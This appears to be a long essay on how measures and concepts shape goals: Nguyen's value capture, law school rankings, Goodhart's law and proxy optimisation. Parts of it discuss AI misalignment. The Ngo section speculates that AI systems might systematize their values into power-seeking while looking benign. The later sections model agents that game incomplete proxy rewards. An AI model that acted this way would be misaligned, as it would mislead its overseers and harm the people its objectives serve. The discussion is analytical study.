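Experience can also change a goal after someone has stated it. The philosopher Elijah Millgram calls the process *practical induction*. As Nguyen explains it, people do not work out their specific goals from a general idea of the good life. They try on the goals that come with a profession or a pastime and see how it goes. If they find themselves interested and engaged, that counts in favour of the goal, and if they are bored or listless, it counts against. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual beginner's aim of moving up the scale of difficulty, and his climbing days filled with exhaustion and dread. Then he began to look for elegant climbs and to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home restored. (He uses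 Millgram's account to explain what is wrong with value capture.)

Agnes Callard uses the term *aspiration* for the pursuit of a value that a person can't yet fully see. Nguyen describes learning to love jazz from a friend who told him what was thrilling about live improvisation. She would have been disappointed, he says, if ten years later he had still heard only what she heard. He notes that Callard's account also requires the learner to begin with a desire to become the kind of person who values the thing. At first, such a learner's goal may be no more definite than "whatever she hears in this", and he can rely on his friend's concepts until he has some of his own.

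These cases might support only the causal claim. The friend's remark changed what the man wanted, and Nguyen's friend changed what he enjoyed, but a blow to the head might have caused either change. If a pill made someone love jazz, the pill would not be part of what he loved, and it would not determine which performances satisfied him. Anyone who holds that concepts help make goals what they are has to explain why we should treat a concept differently from the pill.

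For jazz and climbing, the objection seems largely right. Talk about improvisation helped Nguyen to listen, but what he then enjoyed was in the music, and in principle he could have heard it without that talk. He learned by climbing that he felt dread on hard climbs, and his concept of climbing did not determine this in advance.

The argument works better for resentment. A pill could put a man in a foul mood, but it could make him *resentful* only by making him see himself as wronged. A man who resents his salary wants an apology because he thinks someone has wronged him. If he saw the same salary as bad luck, he might want more money just as much, but an apology would mean nothing to him. The concept of being wronged is part of his want and helps determine what would count as getting what he wants. The same is probably true of wanting respect, fairness or forgiveness, each of which involves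 some view of how things stand between people. It is much less true of wanting fewer falls in old age.

There are limits even for resentment. The man can't turn a grievance into bad luck by writing "bad luck" on a card, because he has to believe that it was bad luck. His belief may also be false. If the payroll shows that his colleague earns half as much as he does, nobody slighted him in this way and there is nothing to apologise for.

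### Can someone be wrong about a goal?

The strongest version of the constitutive claim is that concepts fix goals completely. If so, a person who adopted a concept of success could still misjudge whether she had met the standard, just as a chess arbiter can make a wrong call, but she could never discover that she had been aiming at the wrong thing.

People do seem to discover this. Nguyen mentions academics who pursue publication in the highest-ranked journals even when the work feels boring and meaningless. Suppose one of them defines success as publishing in those journals and does so every year, yet dreads going to work. She is a better test case than Nguyen's climbing because she has fully met her own standard and still has grounds for complaint. Nguyen was tormented partly by his failure to move up the climbing scale, so when he changed his aim, he may have been correcting it or consoling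 himself for not reaching it.

A defender of the strongest version could reply that the academic was never mistaken. She achieved one goal, then acquired the goal of having interesting work, and now judges the first by the second. But on this version, her definition would also determine what interesting work is. If she defined it as whatever the top journals publish, she would still be just as bored, because her boredom does not depend on her definition in the way that checkmate depends on the rules of chess.

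Pain is even less dependent on concepts. A walker's knees hurt whether or not her idea of health includes knees. Regret depends on them most. The academic can regret ten years spent chasing rankings only if she sees those years as wasted, and she may have learned to see them that way from the ideas that replaced her old ones. Similarly, a convert often regrets her former life by the standards she converted to. Regret alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the earlier goal was a mistake, though it is better evidence when the person had doubts at the time.

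Experience also has to be interpreted. Boredom, for example, can count against a goal without showing what should replace it. *To the Bored All Things Are Boring*, an essay in the magazine Comment, treats boredom as data that can matter for a person's well-being, but points out that it takes practical wisdom to tell whether to endure a boring situation or change something. It gives the example of school, where students overwhelmingly report being bored, especially in the higher grades. A child who is bored by piano scales may have the wrong hobby, or she may be three months away from enjoying it.

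Taylor did much to make the constitutive claim attractive, but he does not accept its strongest version. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces Taylor's distinction between weak and strong evaluation. Someone choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream on a beach is evaluating weakly, because she only needs to feel like having one of them. If she drops the ice cream to save a drowning child, she is evaluating strongly, because she sees the rescue as worthier and would think badly of herself for wanting the ice cream more. According to Taylor, such distinctions are valid independently of our desires and choices, and they are standards by which we can judge our desires.

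Critics of Taylor object that the experience of a moral demand proves nothing about what anyone ought to do. Taylor answers that we can't make sense of our lives without treating some goals as worthier than others. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that the standards by which we judge them are independent of us. The case against the strongest version of the view that concepts help make goals what they are doesn't need to settle this, because pain and boredom limit what a person can define as success even if no independent moral standards exist.

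A partial version of this view still holds. For some goals, the facts, the person's earlier wants and her experience together leave certain outcomes in *U*. The concept she adopts settles some of these, and another concept she had equally good reason to adopt would have settled them differently. She does not have the same freedom with *S* and *F*. Before chess had rules, every arrangement of the pieces was in *U* with respect to winning. For a thirsty dog, *U* is nearly empty. For the runner, an early death is in *F* however she thinks of health, but the right balance between her heart and her knees may be at least partly in *U*.

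*U* can also turn out to be smaller than someone thought, because people can discover what they want as well as decide it. A walker who counts every day of 10,000 steps as a success may find, once her knees swell, that some of those days belonged in *F* from the start. On the partial version, she has corrected a mistake, unlike the runner who chooses between two equally defensible balances.

### Ngo on values that become simpler

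A recent version of the view comes from work on AI alignment. In *Value systematization*, a 2023 post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines values as concepts that an agent considers desirable for their own sake, such as freedom or love. He defines goals as outcomes that instantiate those values, such as finding a good partner. On these definitions, every goal depends on a concept.

Ngo is mainly interested in how values change. An agent *systematizes* its values when it comes to see them as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader value. He models this on science, where physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. But while scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data, someone revising her values balances it against keeping her existing values and goals, which Ngo calls *conservatism*. Utilitarians are his clearest example of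 systematizing. They start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care primarily about maximising welfare. They give up some of those intuitions but gain clear answers in cases where they had none.

In the comments below the post, Ngo argues that values are often underdefined before an agent systematizes them. Someone who lives by the rule "don't kill" may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks for the same purpose. She may also think that using a lever rather than her hands makes no moral difference. These judgements conflict, and her rule doesn't determine which she should give up. Ngo says that questions such as "what counts as lying?" are often open in the same way. Cases like these are good candidates for *U*.

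His account also allows more than the partial version does, because it treats conservatism as only one consideration, and a strong enough preference for simplicity can overturn cases that looked settled. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts to lie whenever it is useful. She used to count those lies as failures, so she has overturned a settled judgment rather than filled in a gap. One commenter compares such simplified values to a map and says the old values are still there underneath, so a person who follows the map against them will probably feel bad. That feeling would be some evidence that she has misdescribed what she cares about, but it could also be a habit of feeling that she no longer endorses.

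Ngo worries that AI systems might systematize their values in a similar way. If training gives a system values such as curiosity and gaining access to more tools, it might systematize them into the goal of gaining power over the world. If its values include obedience and human morality, it might instead arrive at the goal of doing what a human would have wanted in some idealised setting. In either case its behaviour might look acceptable at first, which is one reason it is hard to learn an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ngo grants that the account is very speculative. Many of his human examples are moral ones, and he notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, so AI systems may systematize their values much less than we do.

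One critic in the comments objects that Ngo mistakes learning about one's values for changing them. If you are about to send money to a friend using account number A and realise that the friend's number is B, you switch to B without changing your values. The critic thinks the same is true of someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, and who later decides that she cares about whichever gear drives the piston. In the critic's view, she has considered a new question and learned what she cared about. Ngo replies that she need not have made any mistake, and may have switched from caring about a physical property to caring about a function.

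The critic is clearly right about the bank account, because the friend was the person you meant to pay all along. The gear case is harder, especially because Ngo supposes that the gear repairs itself, with new atoms constantly replacing old ones. It is then hard to say exactly what counts as "this gear", but still easy to define "the gear that drives the piston". If the owner had thought about replacement parts before, we might learn from her earlier opinion which of the two she wanted. If she hadn't, her earlier wants may include nothing that corresponds to the friend's account number.

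## Evidence that measuring changes what people pursue

Someone's goals might also change because an institution or a device begins to measure what they do. Researchers can study this more directly than changes that come from reflection, because a measure usually has a starting date. For example, they can compare what people do before and after a magazine begins to publish a ranking, or compare people who are shown their step count with people from whom an experimenter hides it.

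A change in behaviour need not be a change of goal, though. If a woman walks more after buying a tracker, it may only have reminded her to walk. She may have switched from swimming to walking because she now thinks walking will do more for her health, which is a change of means. Or she may have come to want the steps themselves. Her step count could be the same in each case. We learn more on a day when her knees hurt, because someone who wants to be healthy has a reason to rest and someone who wants steps has a reason to go out anyway. Even then, she may go out because she wrongly thinks walking is good for sore knees, so we also have to know what she believes.

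### Two kinds of value capture

Nguyen's definition of value capture has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. They are in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or expressed in numbers.
3. This version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that area of life.

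The third condition rules out much ordinary measurement. A student who wants to work for immigration reform might look at law school rankings because a well-known school would give her more influence. If she turns down the highest-ranked school that admits her for one that will teach her more about activism, the ranking has informed her choice without dominating it. The walker who asks every few months whether the step count is serving his richer goal isn't captured either, even if he thinks only about steps on a given morning. People can lose this control over a proxy without noticing. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit to be healthier or happier and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal.

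Capture takes two forms. In *wholesale capture*, the new value replaces the old one even in what people say they care about. Someone who entered a profession for the joy of it may come to care only about money, and would say so. In *application capture*, people describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges each of her papers by its citations and the rank of the journal, and she starts to write more papers like the ones that did well. A survey of academics' values could detect wholesale capture but might miss application capture, because her answers would not have changed.

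Application capture matters for the constitutive claim that a concept partly fixes what would count as achieving a goal. The academic still describes her goal in the same words, but she now uses a different test for whether she has achieved it. Perhaps she had never considered whether a brilliant paper that nobody reads adds to understanding, and she used citations to decide. In that case the outcome was in *U*, the set her goal left open, and the metric has made her goal more definite. Or perhaps she used to be ashamed of shallow papers and now counts one as a success because 400 people have cited it. That paper was in *F*, the set of clear failures, so she is getting worse at her job by her own earlier standard.

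A friend could find out which has happened by showing her the shallow paper and asking whether it helped anyone understand anything. If she winces, she still has her old standard, and the metric has changed how she applies her goal without changing what would achieve it. If she sees nothing wrong with the paper even after thinking it over, her goal has probably changed. She may also never have had a view for the metric to contradict. Nguyen's first condition allows for this, since it includes people who are still working out their values and adopt a ready-made value as a shortcut.

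### Law schools and the people who apply to them

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) reports that for much of that time, a school's reputation among its peers made up 40% of its score and its selectivity another 25%. Before the rankings, Nguyen writes, applicants often read about a school's mission, visited it and talked to people who knew it. Some schools specialised in academic research, others in corporate law or in serving poor communities nearby, so choosing one made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career.

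The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying the effects of the rankings. For *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland 2007), they conducted 140 long interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff. Schools had increased their spending on marketing to raise their scores in the magazine's reputation survey, and on merit scholarships to attract students with better grades and test scores. Some schools gamed the figures. Many administrators disdained the rankings and doubted that the extra spending was a good use of money.

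Administrators did it anyway because other people acted on the rankings. They feared that if their school fell, good applicants would go elsewhere, employers would lose interest and alumni would stop giving. One new dean said that as a professor he had wanted to ignore the rankings completely, but that as dean he had to think about them. This looks like a change of means. He may still want what he wanted before, but have found that he can't get it without defending the school's rank. Nguyen reads the administrators' behaviour similarly, as a response to perverse incentives that could leave their values unchanged.

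It is harder to say whether a school can lose its goal while its dean keeps his. Espeland and Sauder later reported, on Nguyen's account, that most schools had given up their original missions and organised admissions and teaching around the ranking formula. The staff of a school that does this for twenty years may all privately care about the local community, but it would be odd to say that the school is still pursuing that mission. There were exceptions. One dean told Sauder and Espeland that he informed each entering class he was proud to be in the bottom quartile, because the school took chances on students and sent them into public service, and that he would be nervous if it ever rose out of the fourth tier.

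Business schools are a useful comparison because several publications rank them and often disagree. In 30 further interviews, business school administrators described many of the same pressures, but deans said that having several rankings made small changes in any one ranking matter less. Having several also left the schools more control over their reputations and made outsiders somewhat more sceptical. So the pressure seems to depend partly on whether everyone looks at the same ranking.

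Applicants are a better test of whether rankings change goals, because they can't lose a job for ignoring them. Nguyen concludes from the sociologists' study of online discussions that some applicants were responding to incentives, but that most seemed to care directly about rank. They assumed that the point of applying was to get into the "best" school and that the ranking showed which one that was. Espeland and Sauder also found in *Engines of Anxiety* that applicants took rankings as a measure of their own abilities and flaws, and often saw a rejection from a "first-tier" school as a personal failure. This is some evidence of a changed goal, because someone who used the ranking only to estimate her job prospects would be disappointed by a rejection but would have less reason to take it as a personal failure.

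The ranking does affect job prospects, though. The same book found that law firms regularly used it to recruit and screen candidates, so an applicant who wants a good job and doesn't care about rank itself would often choose the higher-ranked school too. Administrators complained to Sauder and Espeland that applicants turned down schools that suited them better for ones ranked only marginally higher. If employers ignored such small differences, this would suggest that applicants wanted rank for its own sake. But administrators at the schools that lose these applicants are not neutral, and they could easily come to remember an applicant as a better fit than they thought at the time.

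There is also evidence about what applicants did, but it conflicts. Sauder and Espeland found that a school's rank had a significant effect on how many people applied, how many of them were top students, and how many of those admitted chose to enrol. Frye and Ryan, using data from 2014 to 2023, conclude that applicants no longer care about the U.S. News rankings. They ranked schools by the grades and admission test scores of the students who enrolled, reasoning that schools compete for the strongest applicants, so the schools that get them must be the ones applicants prefer. They then checked whether a school that rose in U.S. News also rose in this second ranking the following year. For changes in U.S. News rank between 2014 and 2021, the yearly correlations were between −0.12 and 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

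That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Frye and Ryan had earlier found that their ranking of schools broadly resembled the magazine's, so applicants may follow the general order while ignoring a move from 43rd to 39th. A school that falls may also spend more on scholarships to keep its students' scores up, which would hide any loss of appeal. Neither ranking records why students enrolled. But their earlier work shows that schools with a religious or ideological identity tended to attract stronger students than their U.S. News rank would predict. This suggests that at least some applicants weighed rank against something else they valued, and that rank did not dominate their choice.

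The law school case is therefore strong evidence that administrators changed how they pursued their goals and that applicants changed their behaviour, at least in the earlier period. Some applicants probably came to want rank itself. Nguyen's claim that most of them did needs better evidence of what they would have chosen if the higher-ranked school had not offered better career prospects.

### Countries in a league table

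Nguyen takes a second case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. According to Merry, the committee behind the index published it with a long report on the many dimensions of quality of life, and stated clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report. Governments all over the world became eager to improve their ranking, even though no concrete reward depended on it.

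The ministers' response to the index is more likely to reflect a changed goal than the deans' response to the rankings, because ministers get no reward for it and risk losing nothing as definite as a dean's budget. But the ministers may have changed only their means. Governments cared about prestige long before the index existed, and a minister who has always wanted his country to look better than its neighbours now has a new way to compare them.

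Seeking a higher rank is also a strange way to try to improve people's lives, because a country can rise when its neighbours decline and fall while its own people become healthier. The clearest sign of capture would be a government rejecting a reform it knew would help its people because the reform would not improve the country's rank. Nguyen gives no example of this. Merry's case does show that a published number can redirect a government's attention even when its makers warn against taking it seriously. The claim that the number replaced what governments wanted is plausible but less well supported.

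### Experiments with counts, questions and prices

Experiments can rule out the possibility that people were already changing for some other reason, because researchers decide who sees a number. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin reports six experiments on activities that people enjoy, such as walking and reading. People who saw a running count of their activity did more of it than people who didn't, but they enjoyed it less. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output and makes a pleasant activity feel like work. Counting could also make people less inclined to continue the activity afterwards.

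This shows a change in behaviour and in how the activity felt. While the count was visible, people's goals may also have changed, for example from reading for pleasure to getting through more pages. But if they had come to value output for its own sake, we might expect them to want to keep going, and they tended to want to stop. John and Shelley, who skipped the opera for their Fitbits, kept going for a whole holiday. People who buy a tracker have usually chosen to be counted and may wear it for years, so a short experiment on people who didn't ask for a count could miss the kind of capture Nguyen has in mind.

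Asking people whether they intend to do something, such as vote, exercise or give blood, also makes them slightly more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the *question-behaviour effect*. Wood and colleagues (2016) pooled 116 published tests and put the average effect at 0.24 standard deviations. Wilding and colleagues (2016) put it at 0.14 in another meta-analysis and found smaller effects in the better-controlled studies.

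These results show only changed behaviour, which gives little reason to think that asking about a goal creates it. A woman who gives blood after a researcher asks about it probably already thought giving blood was good, and the question may have reminded her or made her feel that she had promised. Asking can still change how hard people pursue a goal, which is a nuisance for anyone running a survey.

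In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec came closer to testing how much things matter to people. They showed students a cordless keyboard, wine, chocolates and other goods. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would pay it for each item. Then they stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the better bottle of wine than for the ordinary one. The irrelevant number had affected all their prices, but the prices still made sense relative to each other.

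Anyone who saw only the later prices would think that these students had stable values and knew them. Many psychologists conclude from results like this that preferences are often *constructed*, meaning that people work them out when asked, using whatever cues are at hand, rather than recalling an answer they already had. The size of the effect is in doubt, because Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) found a considerably weaker effect when they repeated one of the experiments, in which people set a price for listening to an unpleasant noise.

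The social security digits changed the price students put on the wine, but not their goals or means. The experiment still bears on the runner who has to decide how much her knees should count against her heart. If a doctor asks her for a number, her answer may be partly influenced by the last number she heard, and she may then make a long series of choices that fit it perfectly. The consistency of those choices would be weak evidence that she had that weighting before the doctor asked.

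### Why a borrowed value may fit badly

Nguyen argues that capture is bad for people because metrics fit them worse than values they have adjusted for themselves. He attributes the poor fit to institutions' need for measures that can be used without local knowledge. One of his illustrations comes from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only someone who knew the local soil, weather and game could say how much land it took. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a king's officials can add up acres without leaving the capital, but if he gives each of his soldiers ten acres, some of them may go hungry.

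Grades are easier to compare in large numbers than written comments. A teacher can tell a future nurse and a future journalist quite different things about their essays, but an admissions officer can't sort a thousand comments in a spreadsheet. Large institutions therefore have good reason to want measures that are the same everywhere and leave little room for interpretation. Someone who adopts such a measure as a personal value takes on a standard that other people designed to suit administrators, and she can't change how her university counts citations or how a Fitbit counts steps.

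The other half of the argument is practical induction, Millgram's idea that people learn from experience which goals suit them. Someone who adopts a metric unchanged stops adjusting her goals in this way. Groups can adjust their goals too. Improvising comedians have learned over many performances that it works to accept whatever another performer suggests and build on it. The same habit would be disastrous in a philosophy department, where people are supposed to find fault with each other's ideas.

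One objection is that all our values come from outside, from parents, teachers, friends and religions, so getting them from a wristband is nothing special. Nguyen agrees that values come from outside, but he cares about whether people go on to adapt them, as he did with the love of jazz he got from a friend. He also thinks some of the problem would remain even if people made the metric themselves. Humanities staff at his university met to decide what to demand from the administration, and chose 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to ask for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the targets left these out because a large group could not easily have tracked them over the years. He calls this *value swamping*.

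Another objection is that people often choose to be captured. They buy a Fitbit because they know the score will get them to exercise, and it seems high-handed to tell them that they have lost their autonomy by doing what they decided to do. Nguyen now replies that consenting to a value doesn't make it fit. Adopting a metric is like clicking "agree" on a software licence, where you can accept or refuse the whole package but can't change a clause. An earlier version of his argument did depend on autonomy, but he concluded that it could not survive criticism of idealised pictures of autonomy by feminist philosophers and others.

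This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it leaves a gap in the argument for tailoring. Nguyen supports tailoring partly by saying it leads to a more interested and emotionally positive life. He also grants, in a footnote, that captured people can be wholehearted, energised and fully identified with their work, like a capitalist who lives for money. If such a person checks how she feels, she'll find nothing wrong. A defender of tailoring can reply that she would probably have been happier with values of her own, or that feeling good isn't the whole of living well. The first reply is an empirical claim, and none of the evidence here compares people who tailored their values with people who didn't. The second requires an account of a good life that goes beyond her own reactions.

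Tailoring can also go wrong. As a young man, Nguyen thought exercise meant burning calories on a treadmill, and he avoided it for two decades. A step counter might have served him better, at least for a while. He claims only that capture involves a trade-off whose downsides people overlook. He thinks a clear shared target is worth those downsides in some areas, such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating people. He recommends a kind of federalism, in which people pursue some values on a large scale and keep others for themselves or a small community.

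### Scores in games and scores at work

Nguyen's book *The Score*, published in January 2026, adds a comparison with games. According to a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, also titled *The Score*, it begins with his own career. As a young philosopher, he came to assume that success meant publishing in highly ranked journals. After ten years, he was so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession, and then he decided to write about what interested him.

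In the book, Nguyen tries to explain why people love scores in games and find them deadening at work. Games are full of goals that players take from someone else. A chess player accepts FIDE's definition of checkmate exactly as it stands, and for an hour it may dominate everything she does. Nguyen's answer is that she chooses whether to play. He distinguishes *achievement play*, in which someone wants to win, from *striving play*, in which she takes on the desire to win for a while because she wants the struggle. A striving player can lose and still get the struggle she wanted. Nguyen finds it hard to concentrate beside a river for more than a minute, but he can watch the water for hours when he is trying to catch a trout.

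This improves on the tailoring argument in one respect. It suggests that adopting a simple goal unmodified does little harm if a person can stop pursuing it, and that the goal's content matters less than whether a richer goal determines when she uses it. Controlled use of a proxy works the same way. The comparison also shows why advice to ignore metrics has limited use. A player who dislikes a game can stop, but an employee who ignores her performance targets may lose her job. She can still keep track of the difference between wanting subscribers and wanting to communicate, which may require some subscribers.

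Nguyen handed over one metric he did control by letting the students in his class on technology and ethics design their own grading system. He thought the result was quite good, but cared more that the students had argued seriously about what an education is for. The example is appealing, but it comes from one class that he taught and judged himself, and the students still had to agree on grades that the university would accept.

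A defender of metrics could reply that people in charge of their own goals sometimes need an outside check. Nguyen's book contains a good example for this side, which he says he learned from the television drama *The Wire*. In his account, New York had no clear way to tell which police precincts were doing well, so the city began to count arrests and closed cases. At first the counts exposed corruption and bias that vaguer judgements had allowed to continue. Then officers learned to raise their closure rates by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Knowing that their superiors were counting would have been reason enough to do this, even if the officers never came to care about closure rates for their own sake.

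## Goodhart's law and the fixed target it assumes

Police closure rates at first exposed corruption and bias, but officers spoiled the measure by writing speeding tickets to raise their rates. This is a typical case of Goodhart's law. The law began as a narrow remark about the money supply, though it can sound like a much broader claim that measuring a goal corrupts the goal. Both the original remark and the later mathematics assume that the goal stays the same.

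### From the money supply to any measure

In the early 1970s, many central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Their goal was to control inflation, and they hoped money would be easier to manage. Economists measure money in several ways, some broader than others, and each country tended to choose the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and therefore with inflation. The Bank of England had some reason to trust such relationships. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974), a Bank paper, cites an earlier study that judged them accurate enough to guide policy, then checks them against more recent experience.

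By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might explain part of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for whichever count a country had chosen as its target. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney, the Bank's Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

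McIntyre (2000) attributes the collapse to the ease with which financial institutions can invent new kinds of asset. If the authorities hold down one kind of deposit, people can move their money into another kind that the official count leaves out, and go on spending as before. Goodhart compares his law to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's point that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy may not survive the new one. Goodhart adds that the authorities are also under pressure to show that they have met their target, so they may overlook manipulation they have noticed.

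Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) extended the law to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then gave it the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), is about audits of British universities, and her example is the upper second-class degree, or 2.1. The more people expect students to get a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

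Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities, money and prices. The authorities could observe each separately, so they could tell that the relationship had failed. Strathern's sentence leaves out what the measure is supposed to track. She also dropped "tend to", which turned a tendency into a rule.

The writer Dan Davies thinks this lost something important. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, he points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which is still a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is also a good measure of progress against smallpox, however hard people try to reduce it. On Davies's reading, Goodhart was warning about proxies for the hidden state of a complex system, and the lesson is to target the thing you care about. In another post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies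 notes that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general.

Strathern's wording also makes it easy to confuse a measure becoming uninformative with proxy failure. A 2.1 can become useless for telling students apart even if they learn just as much as before, but this is proxy failure only if they end up worse educated.

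### Four ways for a measure to come apart from a goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under the law. In its model, a regulator has a goal *G*, which gives every possible state of the world a value. She doesn't know *G* well enough to act on it, so she acts on a metric *M* instead.

The *regressional* mechanism requires only noise in the metric. Suppose a college admits the students with the highest marks in an exam, and luck and ability contribute equally to the variation in marks. If both follow a bell curve, a student who scores 20 points above the average will typically be only about 10 points above it in ability. The college will overestimate its students' ability if it takes the marks at face value, but it would still get abler students by raising the pass mark. In this simple model,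 noise reduces the benefit of optimisation but doesn't make it harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact metric can avoid this effect.

In the *extremal* mechanism, someone pushes the metric beyond the range in which it was reliable. Near the ground, wind tends to strengthen with height, so an engineer looking for strong wind could use height as a proxy. But the relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. If she learned the rule from ordinary towers and applied it far above them, she could be badly wrong even though her observations were accurate.

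In the *causal* mechanism, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. The engineer measures the wind on an empty hill, correctly works out how much power a windmill there would produce, and builds many windmills. They slow the wind, so her earlier figures no longer apply. This can happen even if she misunderstood nothing about wind.

The *adversarial* mechanism involves someone else with different goals. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them, and there ended up being more cobras than before. The office workers who strapped their step counters to dogs were doing something similar.

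These mechanisms often occur together. The trouble with monetary targets looks both causal and adversarial, because the authorities' own controls gave banks and depositors a reason to move money around. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories don't exactly match what Goodhart first discussed. In all four categories, though, *G* stays the same. The windmills change the wind, but the engineer still wants power. The authorities still want fewer cobras, so we can call the breeding a failure.

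### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Neth's treatment of subset proxies, which leave out some of the features that true utility *u* depends on, builds on a model by two AI researchers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper they first presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, imagine a person who can't list everything she cares about and gives a robot an incomplete objective. They add three assumptions:

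- More of any feature is better, both for the person and, where the proxy includes the feature, for the proxy.
- Resources are limited. Every feature costs something, and the total cost can't exceed a fixed budget.
- Each feature has a lowest possible value, or floor.

They prove that if the robot settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its floor. If any missing feature were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy's value, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does include. This would raise the proxy's value, so the original state couldn't have maximised it.

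The robot has nothing against the missing features. It cuts them because they use resources and contribute nothing to its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero and the site starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. Maximising the proxy raises the first two to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1. The highest possible total is 20, with all four at 5. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually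 fell below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

One reviewer of the paper wrote that the assumptions about strict increase were "doing a lot of work" (NeurIPS, 2020), and this seems right. The proof requires that cutting a feature the proxy omits always frees resources for something else. But if a repetitive feed drives visitors away, cutting diversity reduces ad revenue and may leave the designers with less to spend. The proxy therefore gives some protection to an omitted feature that supports the measured ones, at least up to a point.

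Proxies can also fail without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose end pays a large reward *M*. After each attempt at the end, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Another state is an instrumental goal, which matters as a means. The proxy gives the correct reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it pays *M*/20. An agent that stays there for ever collects *M*/20 at every step, which is a higher average than an occasional *M*, so it earns the most under the proxy by never pursuing the end. In much the same way, someone who enjoys watching her savings grow, even slightly, might put off buying a house for ever.

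### When maximising the proxy makes things worse

Driving the missing features to their floors sounds bad, but whether it is bad depends on what those features were worth. Neth gives a small example with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is *x* + *y*. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20

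Because of the exponents, increasing a feature takes more resources the more of it there already is, so it is better to spread the resources across both. In the best state, *x* and *y* are equal and use all the resources. Then 2<sup>*x*</sup> and 2<sup>*y*</sup> are each 10, so *x* and *y* are each about 3.32 and their sum is about 6.64. The proxy instead leads to a state where *y* is zero and 2<sup>*y*</sup> is 1. This lets 2<sup>*x*</sup> be as high as 19, so *x* and the total both reach about 4.25.

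Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which leaves some of the budget unspent. One possible route to the proxy's maximum is this:

| Stage | *x* | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All spare resources spent on *x* | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some of *y* given up for more *x* | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| More of *y* given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy maximised | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every stage. True utility also improves while there are spare resources, then falls. In the last stage, *y* falls by one unit while *x* rises by only 0.08.

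If the world starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4, optimizing the same proxy takes it to the same place, worth 4.25, so this time it ends slightly better off. If the spare resources go to *x* first, the world passes through (4, 2), which is worth 6, and someone who noticed could stop there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed *compactness* as a general condition under which a proxy is sure to do harm. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the states that reach this level and fit the budget, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings true utility below the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided the floor of a missing feature is low enough.

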